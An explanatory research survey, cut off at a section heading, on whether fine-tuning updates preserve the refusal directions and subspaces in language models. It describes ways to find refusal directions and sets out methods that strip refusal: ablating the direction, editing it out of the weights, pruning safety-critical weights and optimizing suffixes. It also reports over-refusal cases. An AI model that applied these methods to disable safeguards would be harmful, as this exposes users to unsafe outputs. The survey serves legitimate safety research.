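# Testing whether weight updates preserve the subspaces that carry safety behavior in language models

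## What does it mean for an update to preserve a safety subspace?

A safety subspace is a small set of directions, in a language model's weights or in the values it computes, that researchers believe carries the model's safety behavior. In this literature, "safety behavior" mostly means refusing harmful requests. Developers often train a finished model further, for example to improve it at law or programming, and this can weaken refusal even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Researchers have therefore tried to locate the safety subspace and check whether later weight updates preserve it. Several defenses are based on the hope that preserving the subspace will also preserve refusal. How reasonable that hope is depends on what "preserve" means, which varies between papers.

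### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. It turns an input vector x into the output vector Wx. The vectors the model computes on the way from prompt to answer are its activations, which change with every prompt.

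Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, a name *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) attributes to this addition. In an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's open Llama family, the sum for each token is 4,096 numbers long. Components in different layers interact through this shared vector, so, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out, it makes sense to study a direction found at one layer across the whole model.

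### Alignment training, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text and has no special tendency to refuse anything. Alignment training turns it into an aligned model, which follows instructions and declines harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety part of this training as training on harmful queries paired with refusals. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model based on human ratings of answers.

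Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It adds a change Δθ to the model's starting weights θ, written as one long vector, to make the answers in the new dataset more probable. The ordinary fine-tuning objective has no term that rewards refusal. If the dataset consists of algebra problems, training adjusts θ to fit them, and any change in refusal is a side effect.

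Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every weight matrix. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced and that most of the experiments on safety subspaces use. It keeps the original matrix W fixed and learns the change as a product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output becomes

Wx + BAx.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers. B starts at zero, so the update does not change the model when training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W and discard the two factors.

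For any input x, BAx is a mixture of the 16 columns of B, so this low-rank update can change the matrix's output only within a 16-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional output space. The method does not prevent that subspace from overlapping with the directions that carry refusal.

### The problem that prompted the research

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behavior. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca data, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1%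 for Llama-2. Deliberate attacks were far more effective (fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 88.8%), but the Alpaca result is the one that needs explaining, because that fine-tuning was not intended to weaken safety.

Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Their LoRA runs are clearer evidence that the model lost much of its refusal behavior while keeping most of its measured knowledge. With 100 examples, the harmful share was 2.4%, slightly better than before fine-tuning. With 5,000, it reached 44.8%, while MMLU fell only to 65.3%. LoRA therefore delayed the damage in this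 model but did not prevent it.

The size of the effect varies widely. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, ran one pass of benign LoRA training on 16 combinations of model and dataset, and 15 of the resulting models refused fewer harmful prompts than before. Training on math data lowered refusal rates by 0 to 5.6 percentage points. Training on programming data lowered them by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another. Some runs go the other way. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained Alibaba's Qwen-3-4b on grade-school math, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Benign fine-tuning often weakens refusal but not always, which is a good reason to want a test that examines the update itself.

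### Directions, subspaces and projection

A direction is a vector whose length doesn't matter, so researchers usually scale it to length 1. A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a subspace might have 1 dimension or 50. Projection splits a vector into the part inside a subspace and the part perpendicular to it.

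Take a two-dimensional example in which the subspace is the line along u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the vector is v = (2, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so v extends 2 units along u. The part of v inside the subspace is 2u = (1.2, 1.6). The part outside is the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to u. The squared lengths of the two parts, 4 and 1, add up to 5, the squared length of v. Researchers call the share of squared length inside the subspace the energy in the subspace, which here is 4/5, or 80%.

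The best-known safety subspace has one dimension. Researchers record a model's activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, average each group, and subtract one average from the other; the result is the refusal direction. (There are several other ways of finding a subspace, some of which work on weights and never look at an activation.)

### What "preserve" can mean

Some papers claim that little of the update lies in the old safety subspace. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states this for the weights as a whole. It projects the update Δθ onto the subspace of directions in which a small change to θ most alters the model's output on safety data. It also calculates the overlap expected by chance. If an update to n weights pointed in a random direction, a d-dimensional subspace would hold about d/n of its energy. For 100 directions in an 8-billion-weight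 model, that is one part in 80 million. Because even a random update would almost completely miss the subspace, a small overlap is weak evidence of safety until someone has compared it with this baseline and shown how much overlap does harm.

Another claim is that harmful prompts still produce activations with a large component along the old direction after training. To test this, researchers run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and project the activations onto the direction they found in the starting model.

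The remaining claim is that repeating the whole search on the fine-tuned model finds the same subspace. Researchers test this by comparing the new direction with the old one. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) uses the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and calls the change in direction drift.

One of these claims can hold while another fails, as a toy layer with two-number activations shows. Suppose that harmful prompts have an average activation of (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the refusal direction is the first axis. Now apply a rank-one LoRA update to this layer, with B a column holding 0 and 1 and A the row (1, −1). The update subtracts the second number from the first and adds the result to the second. The harmful average moves to (3, 3) and the harmless one stays at (1,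 1). The update writes nothing along the refusal direction, and the harmful average still has a component of 3 along it. But the difference between the averages is now (2, 2), so a fresh search finds a direction 45 degrees away from the old one. A different update, which multiplies the first number by 0.1, reduces the harmful average's component along the refusal direction to 0.3, but a fresh search still finds the same direction.

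| | Energy of the update in the old direction | Harmful prompts along the old direction | Angle between old and new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | – | 3 | – |
| Update that adds to the second number | 0% | 3 | 45° |
| Update that shrinks the first number | 100% | 0.3 | 0° |

In the last row, a cosine test would give a perfect score even though the signal has lost nine tenths of its strength. Researchers who measure only angles can miss this loss, and the better studies also report length.

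In a model with many layers, an update to layer 5 that writes nothing along the refusal direction still changes the input to layer 10. Layer 10's unchanged weights may turn that change into a weaker refusal signal. So an update can avoid the safety subspace in every matrix it alters and still reduce how strongly harmful prompts activate that subspace.

### Behavior is a further claim

All of this concerns the inside of the model. The toy layer suggests how a safety signal can survive there even if the model stops refusing. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the first number is larger than the second. Before the update, harmful prompts are at (3, 1) and lead to refusal. Afterwards, they are at (3, 3) and do not, because the second number has risen to equal the first. The first number, which carries the old signal, has not changed.

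Guo and colleagues report much the same pattern in a real model. Just before the model began its answer, they converted the activations at each layer into scores for words that typically open a refusal and words that typically open a compliant answer. In the aligned model, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Guo and colleagues conclude that the safety-relevant information remains but no longer controls the output. Because their scores track particular words rather than a refusal direction, this result is related to the activation claim but doesn't test it directly.

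It also matters which safety signal an update preserves. Recognizing that a request is harmful and refusing it seem to be partly separate inside the model. *HARC* (2026) finds a direction for each in Llama-3.1-8B and reports that the two diverge most in the late layers. A test could therefore find the harmfulness direction intact in a model that has stopped refusing.

Refusal can also increase when the refusal direction changes. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of protecting refusal during a series of benign fine-tuning tasks. The method that rotated the refusal direction further from its original position also left the models answering fewer harmful requests. This result is a reason for caution about using the angle as a proxy for safety.

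### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual measure of harmful behavior is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test that the model answers harmfully. Despite the name, the "attack" is often just a plain request. A second model normally judges whether each answer is harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 240 harmful prompts, so 60 harmful answers would be an ASR of 25%.

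A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so researchers also need the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. They measure it on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. This rate isn't enough on its own either, because it is zero for a model that never refuses anything.

Lowering ASR can sharply raise over-refusal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed examples of good refusals into the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, an open model, its ASR ended on average 51.1 percentage points below the starting model's, but its over-refusal rate on one set of hard harmless prompts ended 53.4 points above. This happened even though nearly a third of the mixed-in examples showed the model helping with a harmless request. Measuring ASR alone would have missed the rise in over-refusal. Xue and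 colleagues suggest that over-refusal in general arises because a model trained on refusals picks up on harmless wording that happens to occur in the harmful examples, and then refuses other requests that share it.

After fine-tuning, incoherent answers can inflate ASR. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4b on multiple-choice science questions, the share of safety prompts that drew answers judged harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But models trained on that dataset often replied to a safety prompt with a single letter, and the judge, Meta's Llama Guard, marked many of those letters as unsafe. They therefore recommend always measuring coherence alongside ASR.

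## How do researchers find the directions that carry safety?

To test whether an update preserves a safety subspace, researchers first need to find that subspace in the model before the update, as a reference. Some methods compare the model's activations on different prompts or at different stages of training. Others search the weight matrices. Nearly all of these methods will return some direction whatever the data, so the result is only a candidate. To learn whether the direction affects the model's answers, researchers have to intervene on it and check whether the answers change.

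### The difference in means

The standard method for finding the refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream at the few template tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate direction r. A model with 32 layers and five such token positions yields 160 candidates.

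To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues intervened on the model. Ablation removes the part of an activation x that lies along the candidate:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx),

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and r̂ᵀx is how far x extends along it. They did this at all layers and all tokens, so no layer could write the direction back. The opposite intervention, activation addition, replaces x with x + r at the layer where r came from.

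On 32 new harmful prompts and 32 new harmless ones, they measured how likely the model was to start with a typical refusal opening, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They kept the candidate direction whose ablation most reduced this likelihood on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless prompts, and ablating it had to leave next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The direction also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because one near the output may only encode the first word of a refusal.

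The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Ablating one direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

The ablation can also be made permanent by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, which has the same effect as ablating the activations. After this edit, Qwen 7B answered 79.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% without its default system prompt, which asks for safe answers, but only 22.6% with it, so removing the direction did not remove everything that keeps Llama-2 from answering. The edit hardly changed general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the edit and 79.8% after, although all 13 models lost some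 accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The method needs only the aligned model and two lists of prompts. It assumes that the lists differ mainly in harmfulness, which is doubtful when one list is about hacking and fraud and the other is about grammar and public speaking, because differences in topic and tone can affect the direction too. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" and that their extraction method is probably not the best one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) groups prompts by whether the model refused them, instead of by whether they are harmful, before averaging. The two groupings differ on harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses, and fine-tuning tends to change the number of both.

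### Refusal cones

An average picks up whatever separates the two lists. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, search for the behavior directly. They freeze the model, start from a random direction r and adjust it by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each reduce a loss. The loss has three parts:

L = λ₁L_ablate + λ₂L_add + λ₃L_retain.

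L_ablate is low if the model answers harmful requests when r is ablated. L_add is low if adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests. L_retain is low if ablating r leaves its answers to harmless requests unchanged. Arditi's group used roughly these criteria to choose among candidate directions, and here they serve as a training objective. The resulting directions had fewer side effects, and the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy was on average 40% smaller than with the difference in means.

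The same search can look for many directions at once. Take N perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N of length 1. The cone they span is the set of all sums

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N with every λ at least zero,

leaving out the zero vector. With two vectors, this is the quarter of a plane between them. Negative multiples are excluded because they would push the model away from refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the b's so that directions drawn at random from the cone would also control refusal, and then tested 256 draws from each cone. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest draws got worse as dimensions were added, and this happened sooner in small models.

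Testing an update against a single direction could miss damage to the others, so some later work uses the whole cone as its reference. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026), for example, builds a defense on it.

However, perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, ablating either one also weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. The researchers therefore propose a stricter standard called representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Even under this standard, they found several refusal directions, each less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together produced more harmful answers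 than ablating the difference in means.

The search requires the aligned model, both kinds of prompt and examples of the answers the model should produce. Wollschläger and colleagues generated those examples by steering the model with the difference in means, and they acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the directions can be. Gradient descent may also find a direction that blocks refusal when researchers manipulate it but that ordinary prompts never activate. To check for this, they appended strings of text to harmful prompts and optimized the strings to suppress one of the independent directions. The strings did suppress it, and 36% of the prompts then got harmful answers. This shows that text can affect the direction, but it is less clear whether the model relies on it for everyday refusals.

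### Comparing a model before and after alignment

Another approach is to see what safety training changed. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it further to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The average harmfulness score of its replies fell from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they then fitted the linear map that best predicts the new activation from the old one,

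x_after ≈ Wx_before + b.

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is, so W − I describes the change. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size called its singular value. Pan and colleagues kept the input directions of the pieces with the largest singular values.

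After training on examples of refusals, the model's first ten layers had changed almost entirely along one direction. The number of directions needed to describe the change peaked around layer 20. In later layers, the leading direction predicted well whether the model would refuse, and removing the leading direction of layer 25 eliminated refusal. Smaller directions had narrower roles. One in layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical". Another responded to the phrase "Sure, I'm happy to help" in prompts that set up an imaginary scene, a common pattern in jailbreaks generated by PAIR, an automated method. Removing this second direction stopped the model from refusing PAIR prompts, but it still refused other attacks.

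This approach requires the prompts and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after safety training. It finds whatever the training taught, including the surface style of particular jailbreaks. Pan and colleagues note that it can miss abilities the model already had, such as recognizing toxic content. Their starting model was already aligned, so the directions they found describe an extra round of jailbreak training, and the refusal that Llama had learned earlier may use different directions.

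Contrastive principal component analysis makes a similar comparison between an aligned model and its base model. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most from prompt to prompt. The contrastive version looks for variation that is large in one model relative to the other. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, run both models on the same prompts and choose the unit vector v that maximizes

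vᵀ(Σ_aligned − αΣ_base)v.

Each Σ is a covariance matrix, and vᵀΣv is the variance of the activations along v. The number α sets the penalty for variation that the base model already had.

The formula doesn't account for which prompts are harmful, so the largest contrast could come from other things alignment teaches, such as following instructions or writing like an assistant. The result also depends on α. Lee and colleagues use 100, the value that best helped a classifier tell harmful prompts from benign ones in their trials. At this value, a direction whose variance grew from 1 to 50 scores 50 − 100 = −50. A direction whose variance grew from 0.01 to 0.1 scores higher, at 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, although it carries very little of the activation. The method therefore strongly favors directions that the base model barely used.

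### Searching in the weights

The simplest search in weight space subtracts the base model from the aligned one, matrix by matrix:

D = W_aligned − W_base.

One method starts with D, the difference between the aligned model's weights and the base model's weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits D into pieces and ranks them by size, and the output directions of the largest pieces form the candidate subspace. If D had two singular values, 3 and 1, the first direction would hold 9/10 of the squared size of the change. The method needs no prompts, only the exact base checkpoint that the aligned model was trained from. Some defenses use D to filter a LoRA update after training.

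This method assumes that large weight changes are important for safety. But D, the difference in weights between the two checkpoints, reflects everything that changed between them, including chat formatting, tone and new skills. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that the subspaces with strong effects amplify both useful and harmful behavior, an objection that also applies to other methods.

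Data can help to narrow the search. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, compared what the weights of two Llama-2 chat models do on two datasets. One paired harmful instructions with refusals, and the other held ordinary Alpaca instructions and answers. One of their scores for a single weight W_ij is

the average over examples of |W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij|,

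where L is the loss, which is higher when the model finds the recorded answer less probable. This estimates how much L would change if the weight were set to zero. They took the weights with the highest scores on refusals and discarded those that also scored high on ordinary answers.

They also made a low-rank version. They collected the inputs X that reach a matrix W while the model processes the answers, applied SVD to the outputs WX, and kept the leading output directions. Let Π_s be the projection onto those directions for refusals and Π_u the projection for ordinary answers. The part of W that serves only safety is then

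ΔW = (I − Π_u)Π_s W.

Read from right to left, the formula for ΔW first keeps the outputs that matter for refusals, then removes any part of them that also matters for ordinary answers. Subtracting ΔW from W removes the safety part.

Removing about 3% of the weights with one method, or 2.5% of the ranks with the other, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90% and reduced general ability only slightly. Wei and colleagues searched over many cut-offs to isolate these regions, so the percentages reflect a favorable choice of cut-offs. They also counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, which would include incoherent replies.

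The subtraction also removes from ΔW the directions that refusal shares with ordinary comprehension, which a model needs because it must understand a request before refusing it. An update could damage those shared directions without changing the "safety" part. In a related finding, Wei and colleagues report that freezing the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning helped only against minor changes. They suggest that fine-tuning attacks may build new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

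### Fisher eigenvectors

The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its weights. For a prompt x and an answer y, let g be the gradient of log π(y|x), the vector that says how the log-probability of the answer responds to each weight. The Fisher matrix F is the average of ggᵀ. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue says how sensitive the output is along its direction. Springer and colleagues define the safety subspace as the span of the leading eigenvectors when the examples are safe answers. For a small update Δθ, the drop in the average log-probability of those answers is about

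½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

If F has eigenvalues 100 and 1, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the sensitive direction and by 0.005 in the other. The formula assumes that the update is small and that the starting model already matches the ideal distribution of safe answers. Springer and colleagues call the second assumption idealized and say weaker conditions would be enough.

A full Fisher matrix for an 8-billion-weight model would have 8 billion rows, so Springer and colleagues treat each weight matrix separately and use a random projection to compress its gradient to 4,096 numbers. They used 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. If each completion contributes one gradient, F can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096 whatever the model is like, so only the steep decline within the first 100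 is informative.

The method works on a single checkpoint, with no base model. But a weight change can make a refusal less probable by making it less grammatical as well as by weakening the decision to refuse, and F measures both effects. Wei's low-rank method in effect subtracts a matrix for ordinary text, which Springer's group does not do. The choice of data can widen the subspace further. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) computes F for LoRA's two thin matrices from 500 examples and keeps enough eigenvectors to cover 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues. The examples include helpful answers to harmless prompts, so the "safety" subspace that *SafeAnchor* protects must also contain directions for helpfulness.

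### SKIN-DEEP: several directions, one intervention

Few studies compare candidate directions under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues did so in a project covering 21 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, though each analysis used only some of them. They used 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions, matched for length. They measured separation as the gap between the two groups' average positions along a direction, divided by the spread within the groups. On held-out prompts in their four core models, the contrastive PCA direction gave a large separation, between 2.7 and 3.2. In five of eight models, the refusal direction lay within 20 degrees of the subspace spanned by the top five contrastive directions. In Starling, another of the eight, the angle was 77 degrees.

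They then ablated each direction in six models, at the single layer where separation peaked, and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts. An arrow marks a drop in refusals where the 95% confidence intervals before and after ablation do not overlap.

| Model | No ablation | Top PCA direction | Top contrastive PCA direction | Refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 2% ↓ | 17% | 14% | 14% |
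| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86% | 84% | 86% | 68% ↓ | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31% | 8% ↓ | 9% ↓ | 13% ↓ | 28% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22% | 17% | 11% | 6% ↓ | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 93% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

Refusal fell detectably in four of the six models, and no single method found an effective direction in all four. The random direction had almost no effect on refusal in any model. Four of the models refused fewer than a third of the prompts to begin with, which left little refusal to remove. The 14% refusal rate for Llama-3.1-8B is strange, because the instruction-tuned version of this model gave few harmful answers in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Differences in prompts, formatting or scoring may explain the discrepancy.

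Lee and colleagues also wanted to predict, before any fine-tuning, which models would lose their refusals. Their geometric fragility score adds up, over the layers ℓ = 1 to L,

(ℓ/L) × |d_ℓ| × (1 − |cos(v_ℓ, r_ℓ)|).

Here v_ℓ is the top contrastive direction at layer ℓ, d_ℓ is the separation along it and r_ℓ is the refusal direction. A layer three quarters of the way through the model, with a separation of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.2 between v_ℓ and r_ℓ, contributes 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3. A high score means harmful and benign prompts separate strongly in the late layers, along a direction other than the refusal direction. Across 16 models, scores ranged from 0.16 for Mistral-Nemo-12B to 2.33 for Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B. Four models trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another, had the highest scores, but those models differ in other ways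 too.

To test the score, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune seven models on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples, then measured how often the models complied with 50 harmful prompts. Only five of the seven were safe at the start, meaning they complied with at most 10% of harmful requests. After training on 200 examples, four of these five complied with every request. The fifth, Gemma-2-9B, complied with an average of 68% over three runs and had the lowest score of the five, at 1.32.

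This is weak support, because even if the score were unrelated to fragility, the one model that stood out would have the lowest score one time in five. The other four all ended at 100%, so their final results can't be used to check whether the score ranks them correctly. Gemma complied with every request after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, and differed from the rest only at 200. The results at five examples give slightly stronger support, since Tulu-3-8B-DPO, which had the highest score, was already at 80% while the others were at 4% or below. But Qwen-2.5-14B, which had the second-highest score, was at zero.

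The training setup was also unusually destructive. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 30% to 100% after training on five examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a LoRA update on 100 Alpaca examples caused no such damage. A score that works in one of these settings might not work in the other.

### From correlation to cause

A direction can separate harmful from benign prompts without causing refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top contrastive direction separated held-out harmful and benign prompts by 3.2 standard deviations, yet removing it did not lower refusal at all. Removing the top PCA direction, which is found without labels for which prompts are harmful, cut refusal from 14% to 2%. Strong separation means that information about harm is available along a direction, but later layers may not use it when the model decides whether to refuse.

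The evidence that a direction causes refusal comes from interventions. Refusal falls when researchers remove the direction and rises on harmless prompts when they add it, while other behavior stays about the same. A random direction is a weak control because it holds almost none of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes anything. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) adds a stricter control, a direction fitted in the same way as the refusal direction but to two groups of benign inputs that do not differ in harm. A similar control would be valuable for the top PCA direction, because removing the direction of greatest variance is a large edit that could disturb refusal for unrelated reasons. Lee and colleagues partly address this concern for Llama, where ablating the fourth PCA direction raised refusal to 32%, which shows that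 large edits do not always reduce refusal.

An ablation that has little effect is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues removed each direction at one layer, so later layers could write it back, while Arditi and colleagues removed theirs at every layer. Arditi's group also picked its direction from many candidates for its effect on refusal, whereas the SKIN-DEEP test used the layer with the greatest separation. The refusal direction's lack of effect in Llama-3.1-8B therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result. If a model has several independent refusal directions, removing one may also change little, even if it does cause refusal, because the others still work.

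Even a direction with good evidence that it causes refusal is specific to the kind of prompt used to find it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals in conversation with refusals when the model acts through software tools. A direction extracted from tool use affected tool-use refusals more selectively. When the researchers gradually ablated a direction meant to be neutral between the two settings, refusal broke down at a lower dose in tool use than in conversation in every model where they could measure both. A reference direction taken from chat prompts may therefore be a poor test of whether an update has preserved refusal in a model that acts as an agent.

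## How are rotation, shrinkage and overlap measured?

There are two ways to measure preservation, which Asif and Amiri call anchored and comparative. An anchored measurement projects the fine-tuned model's activations, or the weight update, onto the subspace found before fine-tuning. A comparative measurement finds the subspace again after training and compares it with the old one.

An anchored measurement can overstate the damage. If training moves the refusal signal to a new direction and the later layers adapt, activations on harmful prompts lose their component along the old direction, but the model still refuses. An anchored measurement can also understate the damage, as in the earlier toy layer, where the old signal survived but refusal stopped.

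A comparative measurement can find the signal's new direction. But its search returns a direction even for a model that no longer refuses anything, because the two lists of prompts still differ in topic.

| Measure | Question it answers | Subspace it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the old direction | Has the direction turned? | Old and re-estimated |
| Length of the direction | Are harmful and harmless prompts still as far apart? | Re-estimated |
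| Size of harmful-prompt activations | Do harmful prompts still activate the old subspace? | Old |
| Principal angles | How far has each part of a subspace turned? | Old and re-estimated |
| Nuclear-norm drift | How far has the subspace turned on average? | Old and re-estimated |
| Mode subspace overlap | How much do the main directions of two matrices coincide? | One from each matrix |
| Energy kept after projection | What share of the update lies in the old subspace? | Old |
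| Fisher-weighted overlap | How much should the update disturb safe answers? | Old |

### Angle and length of a single direction

For one direction, the usual measure of rotation is the cosine

cos θ = (r_old · r_new) / (‖r_old‖ ‖r_new‖),

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* computes it at every layer and reads an absolute value near 1 as little drift. Taking the absolute value is risky, because a direction that has reversed has a cosine of −1 and would look perfectly preserved.

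The cosine ignores length, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also report the length of the difference in means before scaling. In their starting models, this length was 2.89 for Mistral-7B and 2.77 for Llama-3-8B.

Lengths from different layers or models are hard to compare because activations tend to grow as they pass through the layers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) therefore divides the length by the average activation length at the same layer. But if fine-tuning makes every activation 20% longer and leaves the gap between the two averages unchanged, the scaled length falls by 17%. Neither the raw nor the scaled length accounts for how widely prompts scatter around their average, which affects how reliably later layers can separate the groups.

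A direction can keep its angle and length while its effect on the model's behavior changes. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, through its released checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the refusal direction already had nearly its final angle and length, but ablating it reduced refusal much less than in later checkpoints.

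This is a good reason to pair the geometry with an intervention. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablate each checkpoint's own direction on 60 harmful prompts that they did not use to find it, and report the fraction of refusals that disappears:

1 − (refusal rate with ablation) / (refusal rate without).

The ratio becomes unstable when few refusals remain. One group of fine-tuned Mistral models refused only 15% of the prompts and scored −0.29. That score reflects an increase in refusal of only about 4 percentage points, or two to three prompts out of 60.

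### Harmful prompts inside the old subspace

Let B_old be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the old subspace. For a harmful prompt with activation h, Asif and Amiri compute

z = B_oldᵀh.

The length ‖z‖ is the size of the part of h inside the subspace. A second measure is the cosine between h and its projection, which equals ‖z‖/‖h‖. If h has length 10 and z has length 3, the cosine is 0.3 and the subspace holds 0.3², or 9%, of h's energy. If training halved the whole activation, ‖z‖ would drop to 1.5 but the cosine would stay at 0.3, so it's worth reporting both.

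Neither number depends on the signs of the coordinates. In a two-dimensional refusal cone, an activation with coordinates (3, 3) points toward refusal and one with (−3, −3) points away from it, but ‖z‖ is about 4.2 in both cases. Researchers who use a cone as their reference therefore also have to look at each coordinate separately.

Researchers also have to measure activations on harmless prompts. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, the activations on harmful prompts may lose much of their component along the refusal direction, even though the gap between them and the activations on harmless prompts is unchanged.

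Shared shifts of this kind can be large. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) studied how alignment training changes activations in three model families. The leading direction of the raw change had little to do with the refusal direction, with average absolute cosines of 0.18 to 0.37. The remedy is to subtract the change on harmless prompts from the change on harmful ones:

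(harmful after − harmful before) − (harmless after − harmless before).

With this correction, the cosine rose to 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.86 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.50 for Qwen-2.5-7B. When the four terms are averages, the expression is the new difference in means minus the old one, so rotation and shrinkage affect it but a shift that all prompts share does not.

### Principal angles and their averages

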